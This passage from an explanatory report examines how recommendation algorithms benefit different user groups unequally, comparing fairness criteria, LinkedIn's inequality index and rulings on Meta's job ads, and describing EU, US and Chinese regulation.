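A larger effect on clicks may not be a larger benefit, and can even be a larger harm. Someone who watches ten more videos a week may have stayed up too late and regretted it. If such regrets are more common at some ages than others, the age group whose clicks rise most could also be the one the algorithm harms most.

### More clicks, less benefit

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built two recommenders for news articles. One predicted what a person actually wanted to read, the other what the person would ideally want to read. Both learned from 898 people who had rated 52 articles in each way. In the main experiment, 6,488 other people reacted to 42 of the articles and then received a recommendation from the remaining ten. This table covers the 2,504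 participants for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles (ratings are out of 7):

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

Participants were also willing to pay 19% more for the second recommender. Everyone had to read the recommended article in the end, so the ratings don't come only from people who chose it. Still, the first recommender's articles were more enjoyable, and some participants may have felt they ought to call a worthy article time well spent.

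Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found a similar split on Twitter. They showed 806 users ten tweets picked for them by the ranking algorithm and the ten newest from accounts they followed. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18), even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Relying on what users say they want also has a drawback, because when the researchers rebuilt each timeline from the tweets the user had said they wanted, it contained fewer from the other political side.

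A company might reply that people leave a service that is bad for them, which is plausible for a subscription they can cancel but less so for a service they return to out of habit. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures the value of recommendations by engagement but reasons that higher retention should reflect greater benefit to customers. In a mathematical model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), users who think only a few steps ahead engage fully with tempting content and can have large regrets. More far-sighted users spend a limited time steering the algorithm towards what they prefer.

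Differences of this kind can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a new design adds 10 clicks a week among teenagers and 4 among their parents, and a click is worth +1 if the person is later glad of it and −1 if not. If teenagers regret 7 of their extra clicks and parents regret 1, the extra clicks are worth −4 to teenagers and +2 to parents. Likewise, the fall in clicks among people over 60 in the video trial does not prove harm. They also finished fewer videos, however, which makes harm more likely.

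Economists sometimes measure benefit as consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment that measured consumer surplus from personalised rankings and found substantial but uneven gains over a plain bestseller list. Researchers can also use surveys to measure benefit. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. They also judged the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives, so questions about single posts would miss part of what they valued.

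### Five criteria and one rollout

Suppose a platform has solved this problem and can count useful recommendations, meaning those that people are still glad of a week later. Its younger users get 10 a week and its older users get 6. The groups are the same size, but younger people visit more often and see 70 recommendations a week, compared with 30 for older people. The company can launch one of four designs:

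| Design | Useful per week, younger | Useful per week, older | Share useful, younger and older | Criterion it meets best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 6 | 14%, 20% | – |
| A | 12 | 8 | 17%, 27% | Equal gain |
| B | 14 | 6 | 20%, 20% | Equal accuracy |
| C | 8 | 8 | 11%, 27% | Equal final outcome |
| D | 10 | 9 | 14%, 30% | Greatest benefit to the worst-off group |

A fifth criterion, that no group should end up worse off than before, rules out only C.

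Requiring equal accuracy here leads to design B, the only design that does nothing for older people. They already found a larger share of their recommendations useful and got fewer in total only because they visited less. Design B brings younger people up to the same share. It has the same average effect as design A, so a company that looked only at the average would see no reason to prefer either.

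Design C gives older people as many useful recommendations as A does, but it gives younger people four fewer. The choice between A and D is harder, because D gives older people one more than A does and younger people two fewer.

Equal accuracy also has several definitions, which can conflict. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) summarises the best-known conflict, which arises when groups have different base rates (here, the share of videos each group would like). Apart from special cases such as perfect prediction, no algorithm can then equalise both the error rates and the share of recommendations that are good. Suppose younger people would like 50 of 100 candidate videos and older people 20, and an algorithm has equal error rates because it recommends 80% of the videos each group would like and 20% of the rest. Younger people get 40 good recommendations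 and 10 bad ones (80% good), while older people get 16 of each (50% good).

All five criteria compare group averages, which can hide large differences within a group. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) tested recommenders on three datasets and found that recommendations could be highly fair between groups but very unfair between individuals.

Some researchers reject equality as the goal. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* cites the view that paying users should get better recommendations than others. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) proposes that a group should not get better recommendations, on average, than a group that contributes more to the system. If younger people contribute more to the invented platform, all four designs meet this condition, including B.

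### Criteria based on causal effects

Many fairness criteria come from research on decisions such as lending and hiring and compare predictions or decisions across groups. Several recent papers compare causal effects instead, which suits recommenders better because platforms can measure them with experiments.

*Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* (2025) defines two such rules for a protected group. The first requires the group's expected gain to be close to everyone else's, and the second requires it to reach a minimum, τ. If older people are the protected group and τ is 2, designs A, C and D all pass the second rule. C passes even though younger people lose, because the rule applies only to the protected group's gain.

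A platform can also give a new feature to some users and not to others. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) discusses a criterion for this case called benefit fairness, which Plečko and Bareinboim proposed. People who would gain equally from the feature should have similar chances of receiving it, whatever their group:

P(receives feature | gain = b, group 1) = P(receives feature | gain = b, group 2).

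The groups' average gains can still differ when this criterion is met. Suppose half of younger people and a tenth of older people would each gain 3 useful recommendations from the feature, and the platform gives it to exactly those people. The criterion is met, but the average gain is 1.5 for younger people and 0.3 for older people.

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) separates fairness of actions from fairness of outcomes. Giving everyone the same design is fair as an action regardless of the results, but the outcome is fair only if older and younger people with the same recorded history do equally well.

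Checks like these require an accurate estimate of each group's effect. Platforms often predict effects for individuals and average the predictions within each group. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that these group averages can be wrong. Suppose a model overstates the gain by 1 click for younger people, who are three quarters of users, and understates it by 3 clicks for older people. The errors cancel in the overall average, but the estimated gap between the groups is off by 4 clicks.

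Persson and colleagues compare the average prediction in each group with the difference that a randomised experiment measures directly. They then correct the predictions by only part of the discrepancy, because a full correction would overreact to chance in small groups. The corrected predictions can lead a company to target different users and earn less, so it may want separate predictions for targeting and auditing.

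### The Atkinson index at LinkedIn

An audit by group can miss a gap that nobody thought to look for. The Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income distributions, measures inequality across all individuals:

Atkinson index = 1 − [mean of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / (mean of x)

Here x is each person's outcome, and ε sets how heavily the index penalises inequality. At ε = 1 the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean takes the place of the top of the fraction. For two groups of equal size, ignoring differences within them, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their outcomes. For designs A and B, this gives:

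A: 1 − √(12 × 8)/10 = 1 − 9.80/10 = 0.020

B: 1 − √(14 × 6)/10 = 1 − 9.17/10 = 0.083

The index was 0.032 before the rollout, so A reduces inequality and B increases it, although their means are equal. Someone with an ε of 1 would give up 2.0% of the useful recommendations under A to have the rest shared equally, and 8.3% under B.

Multiplying the mean by (1 − index) gives each design a single score. With ε = 1, A scores 9.80, D 9.49, B 9.17 and C 8. With ε = 3, D overtakes A, 9.46 to 9.41. As ε rises further, the score depends more and more on the worst-off group alone.

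Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn applied the index to all the experiments it had run over a year. The method has four steps:

1. Decision-makers reveal their ε by answering a question. A company expects a million sessions a week, with half of its members accounting for 95% of them. How many sessions would you give up to make the split 70/30? Someone who would accept a total as low as about 476,000 has an ε of 1.
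2. Software computes the index for users on the new version and for users on the old one, then tests the difference. An increase of 0.01 means roughly that the decision-maker would rather lose 1% of sessions than launch the feature.
3. The software estimates the effect on the whole site. A feature tested only on active members may reduce inequality among them but widen the gap between them and everyone else.
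4. Each month, a team picks the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and meets the engineers who ran them.

ε has to be below 1 if any member has no sessions, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero and the index 1.

The team found that features with no average effect often helped some members and hurt others. LinkedIn cancelled one promotion because it increased inequality, even though it had done no harm on average. Faster pages and a version of the app for slow connections helped the least active members most. The effects on inequality, good and bad, were often unintended.

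LinkedIn's main example is a feature that alerted job seekers within minutes of a new posting. Engagement rose about 2.5 times as much among poorly connected members as among well-connected ones. Only this ratio is informative, because the company multiplied the published figures by a random number to keep them confidential. Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest that poorly connected members were less likely to hear about these jobs from contacts, and that some people don't apply once they see that others have.

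The method's weakness is that it measures engagement. LinkedIn also found that inequality fell when it bundled notifications for its most active members. Those members may have been better off if they visited less and missed nothing, but if they valued the notifications, measured inequality fell because they lost out. Sending more notifications to people who rarely visit also lowers measured inequality, whether or not they want to come back.

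### Equal treatment and the distribution of welfare

Many fairness criteria require an algorithm to treat people of equal merit equally. Merit means whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as productivity for an employer or likely clicks for a platform. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that these criteria take the decision-maker's goal for granted. Their leading example is predictive parity, which requires the people an algorithm selects to have the same average merit in every group. An employer that predicted productivity perfectly and hired all the productive applicants and no others would be fair by this definition, however unequal the result and whatever had made some people less productive.

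They also object that such criteria ignore inequality outside the algorithm. In one of their examples, an employer considers two groups, each with equal numbers of productive and unproductive people. Members of the advantaged group already have an income of 1, the others have nothing, and a job adds 1. A subsidy for hiring the disadvantaged group then ends:

| | Income with subsidy | Income without subsidy |
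|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

Without the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people, so predictive parity now holds. But the only effect on income is a loss for people who had nothing to begin with. Kasy and Abebe add that equal treatment between groups can coexist with large inequality within each group.

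The paper uses Compas, software that scores US criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending, to illustrate the conflict. With the scores adjusted in favour of Black defendants, the estimated gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants was 12 days. The gap was nearly twice as large with the actual scores and about the same with perfect predictions. Perfect predictions satisfy predictive parity completely, but raised the interquartile range of jail time (the spread of the middle half of defendants) from 25 to 60 days. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded traits received different scores as if by chance.

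Kasy and Abebe propose judging an algorithm by its causal effect on the distribution of outcomes that matter to the people affected. An auditor gives each person a welfare weight, which says how much an extra unit counts for that person, and adds up the weighted effects:

change in welfare = Σ (welfare weight × effect on the person).

We can also work backwards from a company's choice of design to the weight it gives each group. Compared with A, design B gives younger people two more useful recommendations and older people two fewer. A company that picks B to improve its users' welfare must think a gain for a younger person counts at least as much as one for an older person. Kasy and Abebe use such implied weights as a measure of power, and ask who gets to choose an algorithm's objective.

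The auditor still has to choose the outcome, the weights and the population. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) suggests thinking about such choices by imagining that you are picking an algorithm without knowing who you will turn out to be. A cautious person with an equal chance of being younger or older would prefer A to B, because both offer the same average but the worse outcome is 8 under A and 6 under B.

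Weighted sums can also justify treatment that many people would reject. If men gained more from seeing advertisements for well-paid jobs, the sum might favour hiding the advertisements from women. A woman who missed a job because of her sex would have a valid complaint however large the total benefit. Kasy and Abebe do not offer their approach as a complete replacement for fairness criteria. Narayanan (2025) is more sceptical of those criteria. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people, which depends on the organisation that uses the algorithm.

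### The levelling-down objection

Design C makes both groups equal by leaving younger people worse off than they are now, and older people would do just as well under design A. The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this to argue against the view that inequality is bad in itself. Lang's *Levelling down revisited* explains that this view seems to imply that the badness disappears whenever people become equal, even if the better-off lose and nobody gains.

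*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods make some or all groups worse off by default, because they minimise gaps regardless of how the gaps close. Similarly, in the music tests on Last.fm, rebalancing the data narrowed some gaps only because men's scores fell more than women's. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues) warns that popular fairness constraints often hurt marginalised people and can leave every group worse off.

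One reply is that many egalitarians value other things besides equality, so they can say that C is better than A in one respect but worse overall. This position is consistent, but it gives nobody a reason to launch C.

A better reply is that gaps in benefit have consequences. If older people conclude that a service is not meant for them and leave, they will get fewer than the 8 useful recommendations the table lists for them under A, so the table overstates A's benefit. Taking something from the better-off may also be justified for a while if it reduces an advantage that would otherwise keep growing, such as an early lead in followers.

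The objection is also much weaker when people compete for the same thing. A useful recommendation for one person does not usually prevent anyone else from getting one, but only one post can have the top place in a feed. Taking some exposure away from a star therefore benefits other creators by making room for their posts.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends group comparisons differently, as a check for structural injustice rather than a complete theory of what people deserve. On this view, a gap is a reason to investigate, but not necessarily to close it by any available means. The paper also points out that replacing equal averages with another equal target does not solve the problem. A platform required to give the same share of each group at least five useful recommendations could comply by lowering the shares from 90% and 80% to 70% for both.

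Several rules avoid design C. Maximin selects the design that is best for the worst-off group, which is D. Prioritarians count everyone's gains but give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, so they could choose A or D depending on how much more weight they give. A minimum threshold requires only that every group reach an acceptable level. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate baseline for each group. If the baselines are the groups' current values of 10 and 6, this rule excludes C, and D is the most equal of the remaining designs.

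*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down that a fairness method causes from losses that somebody must bear because resources are limited. If a platform has 1,000 places for new creators and gives more of them to women, men will get fewer, however well it designs the method. The platform can still avoid levelling down, which here would mean leaving places empty to make the numbers equal.

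### Does the cause of a gap matter?

A gap in benefit may seem less troubling if it comes from differences in taste than if it comes from something the company did. Bi and colleagues describe methods for separating such causes. One splits a gap into a direct part, an indirect part that runs through other traits, and a spurious part that comes from a shared cause. Suppose younger people get 4 more useful recommendations than older people. Of these, 1 might be direct, because the algorithm uses age itself, and 2 might be indirect, because older people have shorter histories. The last might be spurious, because one region has both an older population and few videos in its language. Other methods let the analyst decide which causal paths are legitimate and limit only the effects of the others.

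If older people's tastes are harder to serve, equal outcomes may be impossible. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) compares each group's results with the best that a single list of items could achieve for that group, and calls the shortfall group regret. If the best list would give older people 6.5 useful recommendations and they get 6, the recommender is doing almost as well as one list can. If the best list would give them 9, it is serving them much worse than it could. But the best list can only include items in the catalogue, so a company that buys few programmes older people like could have low group regret and still serve them badly. People's tastes may also partly reflect past recommendations.

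Some users choose to share less data, for instance by turning off tracking and accepting worse recommendations in return, but new users and people with slow connections haven't made that choice. Under the contribution rule, worse recommendations for both of these groups would be acceptable. But poor recommendations can discourage people from visiting, which leaves the platform with even less data on them. Asking newcomers a few questions at sign-up might help them more than any adjustment to the algorithm.

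A gap is most clearly unfair when it comes from a design choice that the company could have made differently without giving up much. Other causes then excuse only part of the gap. If a company has seen the table of designs and launches B instead of A, it can no longer blame the whole gap on older people's habits, because it knew that A had the same average and would have helped them.

### Do people with few contacts deserve protection?

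Saint-Jacques and colleagues point out that the strength of a person's network is not a legally protected trait but still deserves attention. Unlike age, the number of contacts a person has is partly a choice, and some people are content with few. It can also change within weeks, and if a platform gave extra help to anyone with fewer than 50 contacts, some people would drop contacts to qualify. A service built on friends' posts also cannot offer as much to someone with five friends as to someone with five hundred, and few people would call that discrimination.

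But people don't choose much of the difference in how many contacts they have. An elderly person's friends may never have joined the platform, a migrant's friends may use another app, and a graduate of an expensive school may start out with contacts in senior jobs. Harm to people with few contacts can therefore fall mainly on groups that most people agree should be protected. Suppose 20% of a platform's users have few contacts, and migrants are 10% of all users, but 60% of migrants have few contacts. If a design makes each person with few contacts lose 5 useful recommendations, migrants lose 3 on average and everyone else loses about 0.8.

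Whether unequal benefit is unfair also depends on what people miss. A job opening that nobody shared with someone can affect their income for years, while a popular comedy clip is a small loss. A reasonable position is that platforms should always check effects by network size, and should compensate for a small network when they distribute jobs, housing or important news. For entertainment, it may be enough to ensure that a new design does not leave people with few contacts worse off.

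However, the number of contacts may not be the best measure of disadvantage. LinkedIn measured social capital as 1 minus the density of a member's network, so the score is higher when fewer of the member's contacts know each other. LinkedIn called the fifth of members with the lowest scores poorly connected. That group could include someone with hundreds of contacts from a single workplace, but not someone with ten contacts in ten different places.

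### Users, creators and advertisers

The discussion so far has covered only fairness to the people who see recommendations. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* distinguishes fairness to users from fairness to items, and many items have creators who can also be treated unfairly. The two kinds of fairness can conflict. For example, viewers on the Asian short-video platform watched slightly longer after it removed half of small creators' videos from their feeds.

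Creators can also have more at stake than viewers. A viewer barely notices one less interesting video among hundreds, while a creator who loses half of her audience may have to stop making videos. If gains to the worst-off count for more, keeping small creators visible could justify making many viewers' feeds slightly worse. But viewers did not sign up to support creators, and a feed with too many videos that people skip would help neither group. A platform can look for ways to help small creators that affect viewers less, such as showing the creators' videos to the viewers most likely to enjoy them.

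Advertisers want to reach likely buyers at the lowest price. This can be harmless when they are selling shoes, but not when they are advertising jobs. In the earlier example, a job advertisement reached fewer women because showing it to them cost more. Reaching women and men equally would have raised the advertiser's costs or required the platform to charge less for women's attention. The women who never saw the advertisement could not have complained because they did not know it existed, and their own click data would not have shown the loss.

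## What platforms and laws do about unequal effects

A company can try to reduce an unequal effect before launch, in the training data, in the ranking or through user settings. Most laws require it only to assess and explain its recommender. Laws forbid unequal results mainly in jobs, housing and credit.

### Changing the recommender

Checking each group's effect before launch affects users only if the check finds a problem. In one well-documented example, LinkedIn's monthly reviews led it to cancel a promotion that increased inequality. The main drawback for the company is delay, because detecting a gap between groups usually takes far more users than detecting an average effect. A company that has already enrolled everyone it can must run the test for longer or accept a less precise estimate.

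When a platform tests a safety feature, users in the control group can also be harmed. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg had reported on. TikTok withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have helped him. Still, a company that tests a safety feature should decide in advance when everyone will get it.

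When a check finds a gap, the company can give groups different versions. If people over 60 received a quarter of the recommendations in the video trial, their click-through rate fell by at least 7.6 points, and leaving them on the old ranking would have raised the average gain from 2.75 points to about 4.7 or more. But the company would have to maintain two systems, and a 70-year-old who enjoys unfamiliar programmes would get the wrong one. Choosing the version by viewing habits would suit that person better. Li and Tuzhilin in effect recommend this when they advise weighting curiosity less for viewers who prefer familiar content, but their trial did not test it.

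Adding sex or age as an input lets one model do something similar. The gender-aware comment ranking raised women's commenting and lowered men's, with almost no change in the average. People whose tastes are unusual for their group could be harmed most, because the model's initial predictions for them are less accurate. Leaving the trait out protects them only partly, since a model can often infer it from what people watch.

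Reweighting the training data takes little effort, but the evidence for it is poor. On Last.fm's data, it hardly narrowed the gap between women and men and did not help women. Asking the smaller group a few questions at sign-up may work better, but it takes users' time and requires them to give up some privacy.

Platforms can also reserve places in the feed. The boost for small creators on the Asian short-video platform more than tripled their exposure but left viewers and other creators worse off. Viewers there watched small creators' videos nearly to the end in 16% of views, compared with 36% for other creators' videos. If a feed that had shown only larger creators gave one place in twenty to small ones, the overall share of views watched nearly to the end would fall from 36% to 35%, assuming neither rate changed. Viewers would lose little, but small creators make up 99% of creators, so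 one place in twenty would give most of them little exposure.

New users need a different kind of reserved place, which the recommender uses to show them varied items and learn their tastes. This makes the first sessions worse for the new users themselves, because they see more items that don't interest them. If a platform experiments too much, they may leave before it has learned what they like.

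### Measuring gaps without recording sex or age

A platform that does not know its users' sex or age cannot compare women with men or older people with younger ones. Some users leave the field blank when asked, and if the platform infers the answer, it creates a record of information they chose not to provide, which could leak or be used in advertising. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess risks of discrimination, but its rules on protecting minors do not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor.

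Analysts can sometimes avoid the problem by working with probabilities. Suppose a platform knows users' first names and takes from public records the share p of people with each name who are women. If the algorithm's effect is w for women and m for men, the mean effect among people with a given name is

m + (w − m) × p.

Suppose the effect is 3.8 clicks for people with first names that are 90% female and 2.2 clicks for people with names that are 10% female. The gap between women and men is then (3.8 − 2.2)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 2 clicks, which the analyst can calculate without labelling anyone as male or female. First names can also reveal age, because parents' choices change from decade to decade.

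The calculation assumes that women with mostly male names respond like other women. The same assumption is riskier for ethnicity. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses surname and postcode to estimate the probability that a user belongs to each ethnic group (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*). People in the same postcode also tend to have similar incomes and housing, so an estimated gap between ethnic groups may partly reflect income and housing.

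Another method adds errors on purpose. A user's phone stores the true answer but reports it with a probability of 75%, and the opposite answer otherwise, so the platform never knows whether a particular report is true. If the two groups are equal in size, a quarter of each reported group belongs in the other. By the formula for wrong labels, the measured gap is then 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5 times the true gap. Since the platform knows the error rate, it can correct the result by doubling it. That also doubles the standard error, so the analysis needs about four times as many users for the same precision.

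Meta does not report the race of people who see an advertisement, but it does report their approximate location. Imana and colleagues, working outside the company, therefore used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's location indicated the viewer's race. This method works only for advertisers, because it requires choosing the audience.

LinkedIn's inequality index compares individuals, so it requires no group labels. It can be used to detect that a new design made the distribution of benefits more unequal, but not that older people were the ones who lost out.

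### Who sees job advertisements on Facebook

Most of the legal rulings on unequal exposure concern advertisements. Between 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real job advertisements in several countries, including France and the Netherlands. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs typically done by men, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs typically done by women, such as preschool teacher. A lawyer for the complainants told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that the advertisements' pictures and wording were gender-neutral (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*).

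Reaching women can cost advertisers more, which might explain why few women saw the advertisement for a mechanic, but not why most of the audience for the teaching job was female. The comparison suggests that Facebook's predictions about who would respond played a large part. Academic studies make this kind of comparison more strictly, by running two advertisements at the same time with the same target audience. Imana and colleagues cite several that found differences by sex and race even when the advertiser chose a neutral audience.

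The auction that selects advertisements can turn a modest difference in predictions into a very large one. For each chance to show an advertisement, Meta computes

total value = bid × predicted rate of response + quality score,

and the highest value wins. Suppose a garage bids $1 per click, and Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 2 cents when the viewer is a man and 1 cent when the viewer is a woman. If the best rival is always worth 1.5 cents, every man sees the garage's advertisement and no woman does, although a third of the people who would have clicked are women.

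In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads on Facebook. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The complainants did not have to prove how the algorithm worked, because their figures created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. Global Witness had also found differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination.

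France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion about sex on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to fix the problem, but Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Neither the watchdog nor the Dutch institute can impose a fine.

### The American settlement

The United States government used a court. In June 2022 it sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which covers sex and race but not age, and settled within days. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* puts the penalty at $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time. More importantly, Meta had to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. "Variance" here has its own definition:

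variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum runs over the groups. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to people who fit the advertiser's criteria, and its delivered share is its share of the showings of this ad. If women have an eligible share of 50% and a delivered share of 40%, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. For the European mechanic job ads, it would have been about 41%, assuming equal eligible shares.

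According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to bring the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and the variance by estimated race to 10% or less for 81.0%. An outside reviewer was to check the figures, and court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit advertisements.

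The system works by changing bids. In the garage example, multiplying the bid by 1.6 when the viewer is a woman raises the value to 1.6 cents, enough to win. But the garage then pays more to reach women, out of the same budget. The system could instead lower the bid for men, but then fewer men would see the job and women would gain nothing.

Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of advertisements about things such as golf, a hair product or education. In each pair, they declared one copy to be about housing, which switches the system on, and left the other undeclared. The two copies went to different random samples so that they did not compete with each other.

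In all 18 tests by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 tests by sex, the variance was already below 5% without the system, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the system corrects gaps as large as those for mechanics and teachers.

The improvement by race is partly built into the method. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements with the system on, which makes those advertisements look close to the target. However, the raw results for the hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women, also changed a lot:

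| How the researchers declared the advertisement | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| Undeclared | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The voluntary version for jobs and credit was therefore much weaker than the compulsory one for housing.

With Meta's correction on, advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per person reached. In four of six tests with the hair product, both of the groups compared saw the advertisement less, which is a clear case of levelling down. Imana and colleagues tried splitting the budget between groups instead, and this reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The higher cost therefore came from Meta's design and is not necessary for equal exposure.

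The settlement's targets also have two weaknesses. They are based on showings rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also count each advertisement equally, however often it is shown. In a sample of political advertisements, the 19% shown most often accounted for 78.9% of showings. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could meet the target for race while correcting only about a fifth of showings. The researchers do not show that Meta did this.

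### Why entertainment feeds get less protection

Equality laws usually name the areas they cover. The US Fair Housing Act covers housing, and the EU's general directive against age discrimination covers only employment. Another EU directive requires equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services, but excludes the content of media and advertising. EU countries' own laws can go further than these directives. Neither the US act nor these directives prohibit discrimination based on how few contacts a person has.

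Unequal effects are also harder to prove in practice for entertainment feeds than for job advertisements. A court can compare the people who saw a job advertisement with those who were eligible to see it, and missing the advertisement is a recognisable loss. An entertainment feed has no such baseline. If women see more cookery and men more football, the recommender may have correctly predicted what they enjoy. Showing everyone the same mixture would make exposure equal but could leave both groups less satisfied. To prove a disadvantage, a complainant would need to show that one group's recommendations were worse, which usually requires data only the platform has.

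A Dutch case shows that equality law can apply to recommenders outside jobs and housing when the loss is clear enough. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes how the dating app Breeze suspected its own algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze must prevent the discrimination. Dating apps recommend users to each other, so those whom the algorithm seldom shows have fewer chances of a match.

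### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers entertainment feeds but does not require them to benefit all groups equally. All but small platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders and why some matter more than others. X's published weights show how detailed this explanation could be, but a platform can comply with much less detail. A list of parameters also does not reveal how a recommender affects any group.

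At least once a year, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, including discrimination and harm to minors, and take reasonable measures against them. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. An assessment of discrimination could compare the effects of recent experiments by sex and age, but the law doesn't require this. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

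The European Commission has used the rules on risk against TikTok. In February, the European Commission (2026) objected to features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*. On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission argued that the more people watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, which can harm minors and vulnerable adults in particular.

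This claim is about a subgroup effect, since the same design may be harmless for most people. Martin reports that the investigators looked at about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and chose ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They allege that the harm comes from repetition. They found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the evidence. TikTok, which can still contest the findings before a final decision, calls them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

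The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want rather than on how long they watch. People who are drawn to videos they later regret would benefit most, while those who never fill in preferences would probably get a less personalized feed. In September 2026 the Commission also proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement alone. To apply it, platforms would again face the problem of determining users' ages.

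### China's provisions on recommendation algorithms

Since 1 March 2022, China's Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services have required companies to let users either choose recommendations that do not use their personal characteristics or easily switch recommendations off. Companies must also let users select or delete the tags that describe their characteristics.

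Unlike the EU's law, the provisions have specific rules for older people as well as minors. Companies must not use recommendations to encourage addiction among minors or show them content that could lead them to copy unsafe behaviour. For older people, companies must take account of needs such as travel, medical care and shopping, and act against fraud. Because these are duties to provide suitable services and prevent particular harms, a new ranking that made recommendations less useful for people over 60 would not obviously break them.

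The sanctions are mild by European standards. Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that breaks the rule on switching off recommendations can be fined at most 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. Regulators can also order it to suspend updates, which could cost far more.

### Switching personalisation off

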